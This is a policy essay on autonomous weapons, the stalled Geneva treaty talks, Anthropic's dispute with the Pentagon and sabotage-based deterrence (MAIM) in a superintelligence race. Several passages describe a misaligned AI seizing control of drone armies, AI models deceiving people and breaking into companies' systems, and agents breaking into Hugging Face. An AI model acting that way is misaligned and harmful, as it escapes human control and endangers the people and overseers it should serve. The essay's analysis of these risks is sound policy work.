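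Inspectors would also look for different things under a ban on autonomous weapons than under limits on AI training. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) reports that the V-Bat, a drone that can fly in swarms, needs an onboard computer capable of 100 trillion operations a second. American export controls on chips started at 4,800 trillion. Inspectors enforcing a ban on autonomous drones would have to find cheap parts that civilian robots also use, and then examine the software. Companies train frontier models in huge data centres, which are much easier to find. Governments might therefore be able to verify limits on training even if they couldn't verify a weapons treaty.

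Negotiations over autonomous weapons can also go badly as a rehearsal for an agreement on AGI. Max Tegmark, the institute's founder, complained in November 2026 that states had agreed to "just talk about the issue, for the 14th year" (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). If autonomous weapons are the easiest case and talks have gone on this long without producing a binding rule, an agreement on AGI looks less likely than it did in 2020. One encouraging precedent is the 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons, which governments agreed to before armies had used them widely, although few armies badly wanted them.

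### Racing armies

Countries that fear coming second tend to neglect safety. The institute argues that arms races are hard to win. A country can lose by falling behind, but also by keeping up, if everyone ends up with weapons that make war more likely. Learning to show restraint with drones might help governments do the same with AGI later.

In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) describe how ignorance contributes to such a race. Nobody knows how much AI weapons will matter in a major war, so officials may overestimate them to avoid spending too little, and their rivals then respond. Each side also has a reason to seek a conflict in which to test its weapons.

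An army wants to know what its own drones will do, but when drones fight other drones, an enemy who can also predict their behaviour can trap them. The institute expects competition to favour drones that improvise and react quickly, and these would be harder for their own commanders to predict or stop. People could lose control of a battle this way without any superintelligence.

A drone treaty would not necessarily slow the development of superintelligence. A drone's recognition software is a small program on a small chip, and companies would train frontier models even if no army wanted them. Money that a treaty kept out of drones might go into cyberweapons or planning software, both of which the institute sets aside as separate issues. But attitudes to risk might carry over from drones to other AI. Hegseth already extends his case for fielding weapons faster to AI in general when he ranks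 delay as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". A treaty that made armies more patient about drones could weaken this preference for speed, though nobody has shown that it would.

### Who would command an automated army

A general who orders 10,000 soldiers to fire on a crowd has to expect some of them to refuse. If he sends 10,000 autonomous drones instead, he doesn't need anyone to agree, so drones that always obey remove a barrier to atrocities. Engineers could try to build drones that refuse illegal orders, but the institute's 2020 post points out that such drones might also refuse legal ones. If drones can disobey, their owners may be unable to stop them.

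The institute also estimated the cost of such a force. It assumed that a small drone with an explosive charge would cost $100 in mass production, that half the drones would fail, and that delivery would double the cost. That makes $400 per death, or $40 million for 100,000 deaths. The estimate leaves out anti-drone defences, which have improved a great deal in Ukraine. The number of drones is more plausible than the price. The attack would take 200,000, and Ukraine made well over a million in 2024, though people piloted most of them.

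Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, connected this danger with advanced AI in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay. He imagined a more powerful AI coordinating a vast drone army, and worried that a handful of people could run the army without anyone else's cooperation. A misaligned AI might take those people's place, and could then use force without having to persuade soldiers.

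But a superintelligence might not need today's drones. It could deceive people, break into computers or design its own weapons. In 2026, AI models that were far from superintelligent got into real companies' systems over the internet. A rule that a human must approve each strike wouldn't help much if approval is only a software setting. A system that could seize an autonomous drone could probably seize a remotely piloted one too.

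The argument for restricting autonomous weapons now is much stronger when the worry is a person seizing power rather than a superintelligence. A would-be dictator can't outthink everyone else, so he needs soldiers or something that replaces them. This danger doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion or on machines with goals of their own.

Anyone who fears a misaligned superintelligence should worry more about which weapons and networks the most capable systems can reach than about whether a drone picks which tank to attack. The 2025 paper by Simmons-Edler and colleagues proposes two rules that address this concern: a ban on AI making nuclear launch decisions, even under human oversight, and a ban on "AI generals", systems that give orders to human soldiers. The paper bases both rules on the faults of present models, such as invented facts, and on the tendency of staff to trust fluent answers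 too much. Those problems are enough to justify the rules, and concern about superintelligence makes them more urgent.

### Military secrecy and open research

Autonomous weapons could also change how scientists study AI. Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2024) warn that once such weapons become central to national defence, governments will treat machine learning as a military technology and might censor publications, restrict researchers' travel and keep foreign students out. The United States has already refused visas to some Chinese researchers. The paper cites the case of Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist who built up China's programme after the United States expelled him early in the Cold War.

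They expect such controls to do harm and also to fail, because the necessary software and skills have already spread worldwide. They would rather governments guard military training data and the finished weapon models.

This matters to the debate on superintelligence because outsiders can check research for dangers only if they can see it. Anthropic's redactions of METR's report showed how much a company can withhold even without military involvement.

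But not everyone who fears superintelligence favours openness. The 2024 paper criticises leading researchers, such as the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, who want strict controls on AI research. If publishing new methods brings superintelligence closer, some secrecy may be worth having. The argument from secrecy is therefore more likely to persuade defenders of open science than people who want AI research to slow down. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also separate autonomous weapons from AGI, writing that the danger from the weapons rests on fewer assumptions and doesn't require superhuman AI.

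### Reasons that need no forecast

The laws of war require attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. The International Committee of the Red Cross objects in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that people who use autonomous weapons probably won't know who or what the weapons will strike, or when and where. A commander who doesn't know what a drone will hit can hardly judge whether the harm to civilians will be proportionate.

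Accountability is an even harder problem. Suppose a drone mistakes a bus for a troop carrier and destroys it. The commander didn't choose the bus as a target, and the programmers didn't know it would be there. A court might find that everyone acted reasonably, in which case nobody would be held responsible for the deaths. Human Rights Watch (2026) told the government experts in September that rules should make these weapons "predictable, reliable, traceable, and explainable", and that the bans should extend to systems that target people. Investigators could at least use a traceable system's records to find out why it attacked the bus. Reliability is also a reason for limits, because testers need so many trials to rule out rare mistakes.

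Present events also add to the pressure to act soon. In a May 2025 speech, reproduced in EIN Presswire's *Preserving human control over the use of force*, the ICRC's president warned that governments were running out of time to set rules before autonomous weapons came into widespread use. The UN human rights office fears that armed groups and criminals will get hold of them, according to the Turkish outlet Anews.

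The case for restricting autonomous weapons now depends little on the singularity, as the arguments of two prominent campaigners show. Toby Walsh, who thinks runaway growth in machine intelligence may never happen, has spent years arguing for a ban because he worries that armies will trust machines that are too stupid for the job. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, takes superintelligence seriously and wrote *Human Compatible* (2019) about controlling it. Yet he too focuses on weapons that engineers can already build, and his main worry is that a few people could launch enormous numbers of them. In his 2021 Reith Lectures for the BBC, Russell complained that newspapers illustrate the subject with pictures of the Terminator, which makes readers think the weapons are science fiction.

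The effect on war itself may be the most important consideration. Let D be the number of soldiers who would be expected to die in a war, N the number of people a nuclear war would kill, and Δ the extra chance of nuclear war that comes from replacing those soldiers with machines. The replacement costs more lives than it saves, on average, if

Δ > D/N.

If D is 50,000 and N is one billion, the low end of the institute's range for the first year, the threshold is 0.005%, or one chance in 20,000. Nobody can estimate Δ that precisely, or even be sure it is positive. But the calculation shows that the number of soldiers' lives saved can't settle the question by itself.

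Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect autonomous weapons to make wars more frequent, because leaders face less political backlash when few of their own soldiers die. They argue that this problem gets worse as the weapons improve, even if the weapons kill fewer civilians in each war. Suppose a war with human soldiers kills 10,000 civilians and one with better weapons kills 6,000. If the better weapons make wars twice as common, civilian deaths still rise by a fifth.

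Thinking about far more advanced machines can hinder efforts to regulate present ones. The 2025 paper criticises definitions of autonomous weapons that rely on thresholds such as "superhuman learning". One influential definition covers only systems that expand their own abilities beyond human expectations without any human intervention. A position paper that China submitted to the Geneva talks in 2018 included a similar test and counted only weapons that nobody could switch off. The Harpy, the Kargu-2 and the V2U would all fall outside such a definition, so a government could support a ban based on it without giving up any weapon it owns.

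### Are AI weapons objectionable in themselves?

Some people think a weapon's use of AI is no reason to object to it. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers, because a robot doesn't panic or take revenge and doesn't need to shoot first to save itself. On this view, people should judge a weapon by what it does. An automatic gun that shoots down missiles protects a ship's crew, and a drone that reliably recognised tanks would be better than shelling the village where the tanks were parked.

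The institute accepts part of this. It would not restrict defences against missiles and other unmanned objects, it is less worried about weapons that attack vehicles, and it admits that drones could become good at sparing children and the wounded. But the same accuracy would let a killer pick out an ethnic group or a list of named people.

The Holy See rejects the view more completely. In a position paper submitted in November 2026, which Payne summarises in *Vatican To UN Weapons Conference*, it argues that machines can only calculate, while moral judgment requires conscience and the recognition of other people as people. Even a perfectly accurate drone would fail this standard. Not everyone will find this persuasive, since a soldier who drops a bomb from ten kilometres up doesn't recognise the people below in this way either.

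These disagreements matter because improvements in AI affect the reasons for limits differently.

| Reason for limiting autonomous weapons | As the weapons get better |
|---|---|
| They attack the wrong targets | Weaker |
| Nobody answers for a wrongful attack | About the same |
| Machines should not decide who dies | The same |
| Leaders start wars more readily | Stronger |
| A few people can use force without soldiers' consent | Stronger |
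| A misaligned system could take control of them | Stronger |

Only the last row requires a machine whose aims its owners oppose. A government that restricts autonomous weapons only because they make mistakes should expect to lift those restrictions if AI keeps improving, perhaps within a few years.

Others accept narrow AI in weapons but object to more general systems, because they think the danger grows with the machine's intelligence. A military superintelligence might be catastrophic even if it obeyed its owners perfectly, since they could use it against everybody else. This view supports keeping large general-purpose models out of autonomous weapons. Simmons-Edler and colleagues recommend the same rule for a different reason, because they fear that such models would allow armies to fight without any people on the battlefield. People worried about superintelligence and people worried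 about drones could both support that rule, which would still allow autonomous weapons that don't use these models, such as the Harpy.

### Do distant fears crowd out present ones?

Critics of talk about superintelligence often claim that it distracts people from harm that AI is already doing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, others about its present effects on society, and others about its benefits. The researchers then asked participants how worried they were about various risks. They had registered their plans in advance, so they couldn't switch to a more convenient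 analysis afterwards without anyone noticing.

Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about present harms, which should have fallen if distraction worked as the critics describe. Participants were also much more concerned about present harms than about existential ones.

The experiments are good evidence about the public's immediate reactions, but much weaker evidence about diplomats and budgets. A person can worry about a second thing without worrying less about the first, but a foreign ministry with three arms-control specialists can't send all of them to two meetings at once, and a foundation can't give the same million dollars to both superintelligence research and a campaign against drones. A few headlines are also a poor substitute for years of news coverage. The experiments concerned AI in general, so they don't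 show whether talk of superintelligence makes campaigners against autonomous weapons sound less credible, which was Russell's complaint about the Terminator. Researchers could study crowding-out more directly by tracking how foundations and ministries have divided their money and staff since 2022.

Kritski and Almeida argue in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* (2026) that fear of extreme outcomes can help. They point out that fear of nuclear catastrophe built public support for arms control, and international pressure led to the 1972 convention against biological weapons. They hope for something similar with military AI, and mention that American and Chinese officials resumed talks about AI in May 2026.

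Kritski and Almeida's examples are weaker evidence than they suggest. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme after joining it. Fear may lead governments to sign a treaty without making them obey it. Kritski and Almeida also say they mean harm that people cause with advanced AI, not "the fantasy of machines deciding to exterminate humanity". Their argument therefore supports taking the worst present dangers seriously, but it doesn't show that fear of superintelligence would help.

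### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Hegseth's January 2026 strategy called for AI contracts that allow "any lawful use", and by February companies reluctant to help the Pentagon with fully autonomous weapons were facing threats, according to Crux's *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons-development* (2026). Anthropic insisted on exceptions that would stop the Pentagon from using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

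Amodei gave his reasons in a public statement on 26 February. He wrote that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but objected that present frontier models were "simply not reliable enough" to power them and that proper safeguards didn't yet exist. He also said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable. The Pentagon replied that it didn't want to build weapons that operated without human involvement, but that a supplier shouldn't decide which lawful operations the armed forces could carry out.

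On 27 February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use for sabotage. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks and said the agreement contained similar limits.

Anthropic sued, and on 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the government's measures. She found that the company was likely to prove that officials had illegally punished it for criticising them in public, and noted that the Pentagon could simply have stopped using its models. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case. Both rulings were preliminary and concerned free speech and the government's powers over its suppliers,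 so neither court decided whether a machine should be allowed to choose targets.

Neither side's public argument depended on superintelligence, even though Amodei's essay a month earlier had linked drone armies to much more powerful AI. He may have thought officials would take an argument about faulty products more seriously than one about coups, or he may have considered reliability the more pressing problem. But if the models become reliable, the reliability argument in his February statement will weaken and the argument in his essay will become stronger. A lasting limit would therefore need more justification than the February statement gives.

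### The Geneva conference

Governments discussed the same weapons in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026, at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding agreement by the end of the year. In October, 163 countries, 92% of those taking part, had voted in a General Assembly committee for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and nine countries abstained, according to The New Arab's *Guterres urges legally binding restrictions on 'killer robots' and autonomous weapons*. But the convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision.

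Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed opening negotiations on binding rules, but the proposal failed. The conference gave a group of government experts two more years to work on an agreement and asked them to recommend in 2028 whether it should be legally binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations refused to accept the word "negotiate", so the members settled on "develop". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that a binding treaty was still possible, as Anews reports. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the result "watered-down".

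Officials and organisations that wanted a treaty gave familiar reasons. Guterres cited humanitarian, legal, ethical and security challenges. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, said a machine must never have the power to decide whether a human lives or dies. The ICRC wanted to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. Countries that opposed new rules could answer that the laws of war already apply to these weapons.

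Some of the language came closer to the debate about superintelligence. RIIAL's *Santa Sede*, a Spanish account of the Holy See's paper, reports the paper's warning that opposing algorithms could interact in unforeseen ways and set off a rapid, uncontrollable escalation. This is the flash war that Scharre describes, which requires only fast machines. The Holy See added that nominal supervision isn't real control when events move too quickly for anyone to intervene. In a joint statement with two other groups before the conference, Human Rights Watch referred to the "existential dangers" of autonomous weapons, but the dangers it listed were unlawful killings, indiscriminate attacks, biased algorithms and a loss of accountability. Even Tegmark, whose institute is best known for its warnings about superintelligence, complained about atrocities that the weapons already make possible. The mention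 of fears of AI "going rogue" came from an Associated Press reporter, in the article that the Los Angeles Times published.

None of these statements or papers invokes superintelligence. Delegations said much more that week, so a government may have raised it elsewhere, but it clearly wasn't the main argument for a treaty, and there is no sign that it pushed other subjects aside. Procedural quarrels, however, stopped the conference from reviewing the convention's existing rules on weapons such as mines. According to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia had used its first statement at a preparatory meeting to demand that campaign groups keep to their specialities and accuse no governments.

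A government that wanted to discuss far more capable military AI would probably do better in another forum, since the experts' mandate covers only lethal autonomous weapons. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports that the UN held its first meeting on military AI in general in June, also in Geneva. It was an informal exchange of views, with no treaty under consideration.

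## Does the prospect of superintelligence justify arming faster?

American officials often describe AI as a race. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads a White House task force that Trump created in October 2026 to keep the country ahead. "The risk of not being first is high," he said, according to the Hindustan Times article *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. Senator Elissa Slotkin compared the AI race to the nuclear race at a May 2026 hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities*.

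The argument for arming faster is strongest if AI progress explodes. A country a few months ahead could then have far better AI than its rival. It might use that AI to break into the rival's networks, design new weapons and perhaps disable its nuclear forces. The rival could then never catch up, however good its reasons for holding back had been. Even a small chance of such a defeat might justify a great deal of spending.

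The argument for arming faster assumes that a lead in AI lasts long enough to matter and that the leader can turn better AI into military force. It also assumes that a rival can't copy the AI or attack before the AI is ready.

### Three months ahead

Estimates of the American lead over China in AI range from two months to a year. The Cipher Brief's April 2026 opinion article *America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* put it at two to three months, while Slotkin said six to twelve. In June, The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* reported three to six months, or closer to seven by Epoch AI's estimate. Companies in both countries have unreleased models that outsiders can't test, so the true gap could be larger or smaller.

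A small gap now could become a large one. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that a country whose AI systems did all of its AI research could pull far ahead of its rivals. Suppose two countries have equal stocks of chips, and their software efficiency follows the series of doubling times that Chan and colleagues calculated, with one country three months behind the other. The leader's software is 1.6 times as efficient as the follower's at the start and 14 times as efficient about 17 months later.

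But the follower will still have equally good software in three months unless the leader stops it, so the lead is decisive only if the leader can do something decisive in that time. More chips would lengthen the lead. Theft would shorten it, and Hendrycks and Khoja call security at most AI labs "remarkably lax", so spies might copy a model soon after a company trained it. Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI means artificial superintelligence) that China has less computing power and might not keep up even if it had the same models.

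The April article argues that AI improves continuously, so no single threshold gives anyone a decisive advantage. That is a good reason not to treat AGI as a finish line, but one side could still gain a decisive lead by steadily improving much faster than the other.

### Turning better AI into force

Three months is short in military procurement, where new munitions can take years to reach troops. The June article estimates that armed forces also need years to turn new AI into a battlefield advantage.

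Staff work can change faster. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told Congress in May that nine writers in an Army corps had used the department's AI platform to write an operations order, the detailed plan for a large operation, in six weeks (*Statement by the Honorable Emil Michael*, 2026). He said such an order had normally taken six to nine months. The order was for an exercise, and he didn't tell Congress how good it was. Even an excellent plan wouldn't increase the army's supply of missiles.

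A lead could matter soonest in cyberspace. Chan and colleagues give it as an example of an area where a state could turn a modest lead into a decisive one.

Nuclear weapons are the biggest obstacle to a complete victory. Delaney notes that a country can keep its nuclear command systems off outside networks, and doubts that even a swarm of tiny drones could block every missile launcher. If a country had 600 warheads and a surprise attack disabled 95% of them, 30 would remain. To leave fewer than one on average, the attack would have to disable more than 99.8%. An early superintelligence might help its owner win a conventional war but still be unable to disable that large a share of an enemy's warheads.

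### Deterrence by sabotage

A rival can also act before the leader is ready. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former Google chief) and Alexandr Wang (now at Meta) argue that a great power would sabotage a rival's project rather than let that rival build a superintelligence that could dominate it. If every power knows this, none has much reason to try to build one.

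"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a standoff in which states threaten to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project before it succeeds. It calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, in which countries threatened to retaliate after an attack. A state would start with spying and covert sabotage, such as damaging a training run, then move to open cyberattacks. As a last resort, it would bomb data centres or their power supplies.

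Invented scores help to show the incentives. The table gives one state's score for each combination of choices, without sabotage.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 6 | 0 |
| State races | 8 | 3 |

The state scores more by racing, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both race and each scores 3, although each would have scored 6 if both had held back.

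Now suppose that a state whose project is wrecked scores 2. If the chance of this is q, racing against a rival that holds back is worth

8(1 − q) + 2q = 8 − 6q.

This is less than 6 if q is above one third, so holding back can be the better choice even if sabotage isn't certain.

The threat of sabotage must also be believable. Suppose a successful saboteur scores 5 if peace holds and −25 if the attack starts a war. A state too weak to race would otherwise score 0, so it gains from sabotage if the chance of war is below one in six. A state that could score 3 by racing gains from sabotage only if that chance is below one in fifteen. This fits Delaney's suggestion that Russia, which can't otherwise compete in AI, may have more reason than China to attack American projects.

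### Detection, thresholds and escalation

Critics doubt that states could detect a bid for superintelligence in time. David Abecassis argues that fully automated research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time at months to years, and that frontier data centres are too large and hot to hide easily underground.

Spies can find a building much more easily than they can tell what its computers are doing. Even METR, with access to Anthropic's records, could give only a wide range for how much the company's progress had sped up. A foreign intelligence agency might steal better data, but it would still have to decide whether the data justified an attack.

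It is also unclear what should trigger sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at fully autonomous AI research, leaving companies free to use AI as an assistant. But automation increases gradually, and no particular share of automated work would clearly mark a bid for dominance. Delaney warns that a country could keep taking small steps, none of them alarming enough to provoke a response.

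Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without exact lines. American generals have never specified which cyberattacks on the country's infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down the power grid with a cyberattack. The comparison offers limited reassurance, because a rival would gain little from blacking out American cities in peacetime. A government that expected superintelligence to bring permanent dominance would have much more reason to test a vague threat.

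Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, object that the threat of sabotage gives a state little reason to stop its project, because it loses the project either way. This objection is strong if only one side has to stop. In the table, a state that holds back gets 6 only because its rival also holds back. Delaney thinks a China worried enough to attack American projects would probably also accept limits on its own projects.

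The worst danger is that sabotage leads to war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence creates this danger, and that clear warnings and gradual steps would reduce it. They are right that states might attack each other's projects even if nobody had proposed MAIM. But the American action against Iran's nuclear programme, which they use as a comparison, is a poor guide to a conflict with China, which could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

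Making AI projects more secure could increase the danger. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) says deterrence slows both sides, but warns that if AI projects became resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, the only deterrent left would be the threat of missile strikes. Delaney therefore lists two options for people who favour MAIM: leaving data centres somewhat vulnerable, and building them far from towns and military bases. Weaker security would also make it easier for criminals to steal dangerous models. The 2026 US defence act instead orders the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft and sabotage, according to Lawfare.

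Delaney estimates that, if the United States is ahead, there is a 70% chance that China would expect a superintelligent America to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that it would then sabotage American AI enough to delay it by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplying these gives MAIM about a 25% chance of working, and implies a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States doesn't back down. These are one person's judgments, but both numbers matter to anyone who relies on deterrence.

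### Drones and the race for AI

Most of what armies buy when they "arm faster" has little to do with this race.

| | Racing to superintelligence | Fielding autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Who does most of the work | A few AI companies | Armed forces and arms makers |
| What they need most | Advanced chips, electricity and researchers | Cheap parts, factories and trained troops |
| When it pays off | If AI becomes far more capable | In the next war |
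| What a rival fears | Permanent domination | Defeat in battle |

A government could pursue either policy without the other. It could buy a million drones and agree to limits on AI research, or fund enormous data centres and ban autonomous weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* discusses drones separately from deterrence.

Buying drones quickly does little to help a country build superintelligence first. Drones don't train frontier models, and money spent on them can't also buy chips. But they could help a country use a lead once it had one. Aaron Estes, a former defence official quoted in the June article, thinks that once models are good enough, the advantage goes to whoever deploys them fastest. An army that already flies large numbers of drones, and can test and install new software within weeks, would benefit from better AI sooner than one that started from nothing.

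The prospect of superintelligence is an argument for adaptable equipment, good testing and factories that can change what they make. It doesn't support stockpiling today's drones, which would probably be out of date by the time a superintelligence could use them. A country that needs those drones to deter an invasion next year has sufficient reason to buy them, whatever happens to AI.

Drones may matter more as a way to stop someone else's AI project. Ukraine used them against distant airfields in Operation Spiderweb. Data centres are also fixed targets, and an attacker might disable one by hitting its power supply or cooling equipment. Governments that expect a race to superintelligence therefore have a reason to defend data centres against drones, even if they think autonomous weapons are overrated.

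The race for superintelligence is also the more likely of the two to cause a pre-emptive war. A country that expects to lose a battle to better drones can buy drones of its own, but one that expects to become permanently powerless may prefer to fight while it still has a chance. Suppose its leaders value their position at 100 now, expect a war to leave them with 20, and expect to have 5 if their rival gets superintelligence. They would choose war, although a promise to leave them with 30 would be better for both sides.

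But nobody could enforce the promise afterwards. Delaney suggests that the United States could train its AI systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments. This might reassure China a little, but the engineers who trained the systems to refuse could probably retrain them to help.

### What officials are preparing for

Section 1535 of the 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to consider such questions. The law's text, in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), creates a committee of the department's most senior officials, led by the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. When Mike Rounds proposed it in the U.S. Senate in July 2025, he called it the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee. Its duties include:

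- writing a policy for AI more advanced than any that exists, including AGI
- forecasting which technologies could lead to AGI
- assessing whether adversaries are pursuing AGI, and how to defend against it
- planning how people could override advanced AI and how commanders would keep control of operations

The committee must meet at least every three months. The deputy secretary must report its findings to Congress by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part. The committee ends on 31 December 2027.

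The law required the Pentagon to set up the committee by 1 April 2026, but Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by 30 June that it existed or had met. The Pentagon doesn't have to announce the committee's creation or its meetings, so the committee may be working in private. It has no staff or budget of its own, and Basumallik and colleagues worry that its busy members will leave the work to subordinates.

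Some members of Congress take the prospect seriously. In March, Senator Jim Banks asked Hegseth for a briefing within 60 days and suggested questions for the committee. In his letter, printed in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), he asks whether AI that improves AI could give one side an enduring lead, and how China might sabotage American projects or hide its own. The argument for speed depends on almost exactly these questions. A proposed amendment filed with the House Rules Committee in June 2026 would make the Pentagon's AI chief responsible for preparing the department for AGI.

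The Pentagon's leaders mostly talk about nearer goals. Michael, whose job gives him a seat on the committee, told Congress that he had cut the department's priority technologies from fourteen to six to focus on those that would matter most on the battlefield in the near term. One of the six is "applied" AI. Hegseth's January strategy, from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon, describes the military's adoption of AI as "a race". Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* reports that when he told senators the United States must "stay ahead", his examples were battlefield awareness and targeting speed. The military can race to adopt such tools even if nobody builds a superintelligence.

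The White House uses "superintelligence" for AI in general as well as for superintelligence itself. *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight*, in The Business Times, reports that Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that Trump wanted the country to "stay the leaders in superintelligence", which could mean any AI. Clayton's task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has 120 days to report. Counting from Trump's announcement on 4 October, its report is due on 1 February 2027, the day after the Pentagon committee's. Michael is a vice chair of the task force, so he has a part in both reports.

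Writers at American military colleges have gone further than the officials, but their advice is less practical. *The Singleton Paradox* (Zweibelson, 2023), an article from Marine Corps University Press, borrows Bostrom's idea of a "singleton", a single decision-maker with control over all of civilization. Zweibelson thinks a superintelligent singleton might end war, or cause a catastrophic war between those who had one and those still trying to build one. He complains that the armed forces concentrate on tactics and equipment and have no serious debate on the subject. He also thought in 2023 that such a machine was decades if not centuries away, so his article supports studying the problem more than buying weapons.

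American officials know less about what China's leaders want. In their 2026 threat assessment, which the June article summarises, the US intelligence agencies conclude that Beijing aims to replace the United States as the world's AI leader by 2030. That could mean selling more AI and using it more widely, without trying to build superintelligence. Delaney thinks influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If they do doubt it, the United States could be racing against a country with a different goal, though an American crash programme might persuade China to pursue superintelligence too.

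### Between racing and holding back alone

Jim Mitre of RAND describes a related dilemma in *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025). A crash programme to build AGI might provoke China into racing, while a moratorium might let China or another country get ahead. The officials who reject a slowdown mostly argue against the moratorium. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, called it "unilateral disarmament" in September, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. In October Scott Kupor, another vice chair of Clayton's task force, said that slowing down wouldn't stop adversaries, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Both points are reasonable if only one country slows down, but much weaker against an agreement under which both countries slow down and can check on each other.

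Chan and colleagues recommend starting with measures that require less trust, such as sharing information about incidents. If the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had entered a Chinese government network instead, Beijing might have mistaken the intrusion for an American attack. A prompt warning through an agreed channel could prevent a dangerous response, and neither country would have to slow its research to set up that channel.

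Limits on research need better verification. Inspectors could look for large data centres by their electricity use, cooling equipment and chip deliveries, which Banks also lists as possible signs of secret projects. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest technology that confirms where chips are, and AI-assisted inspections. Establishing what the chips are doing would be harder, since a company can use the same ones to serve customers or to run AI systems that do research. Chan and colleagues want governments to fund work on this before they need it.

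In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, propose a more limited form of restraint. They would set thresholds at which automated AI research becomes dangerous. A company that passed one would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety or to wider use of existing AI. They also want to extend the American lead over China, to gain influence in negotiations and time to manage the risks. A country with a seven-month lead could spend three months on safety and still be ahead. But China could not tell from a longer American lead whether the United States meant to use it to proceed cautiously or to seek conquest.

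An agreed limit on the pace of progress would deal with this more directly. Chan and colleagues raise the option of limiting how much capabilities can increase in a given period. If both countries accepted at most one doubling of software efficiency every six months, efficiency would grow about sevenfold in 17 months, instead of about 500-fold as in the earlier example. A three-month lead would make one side's software 1.4 times as efficient as the other's, instead of 14 times, so each side would have much less to gain by racing and less reason to attack. To agree on such a limit, the two governments would first need a measure of progress that both accepted and neither could easily manipulate.
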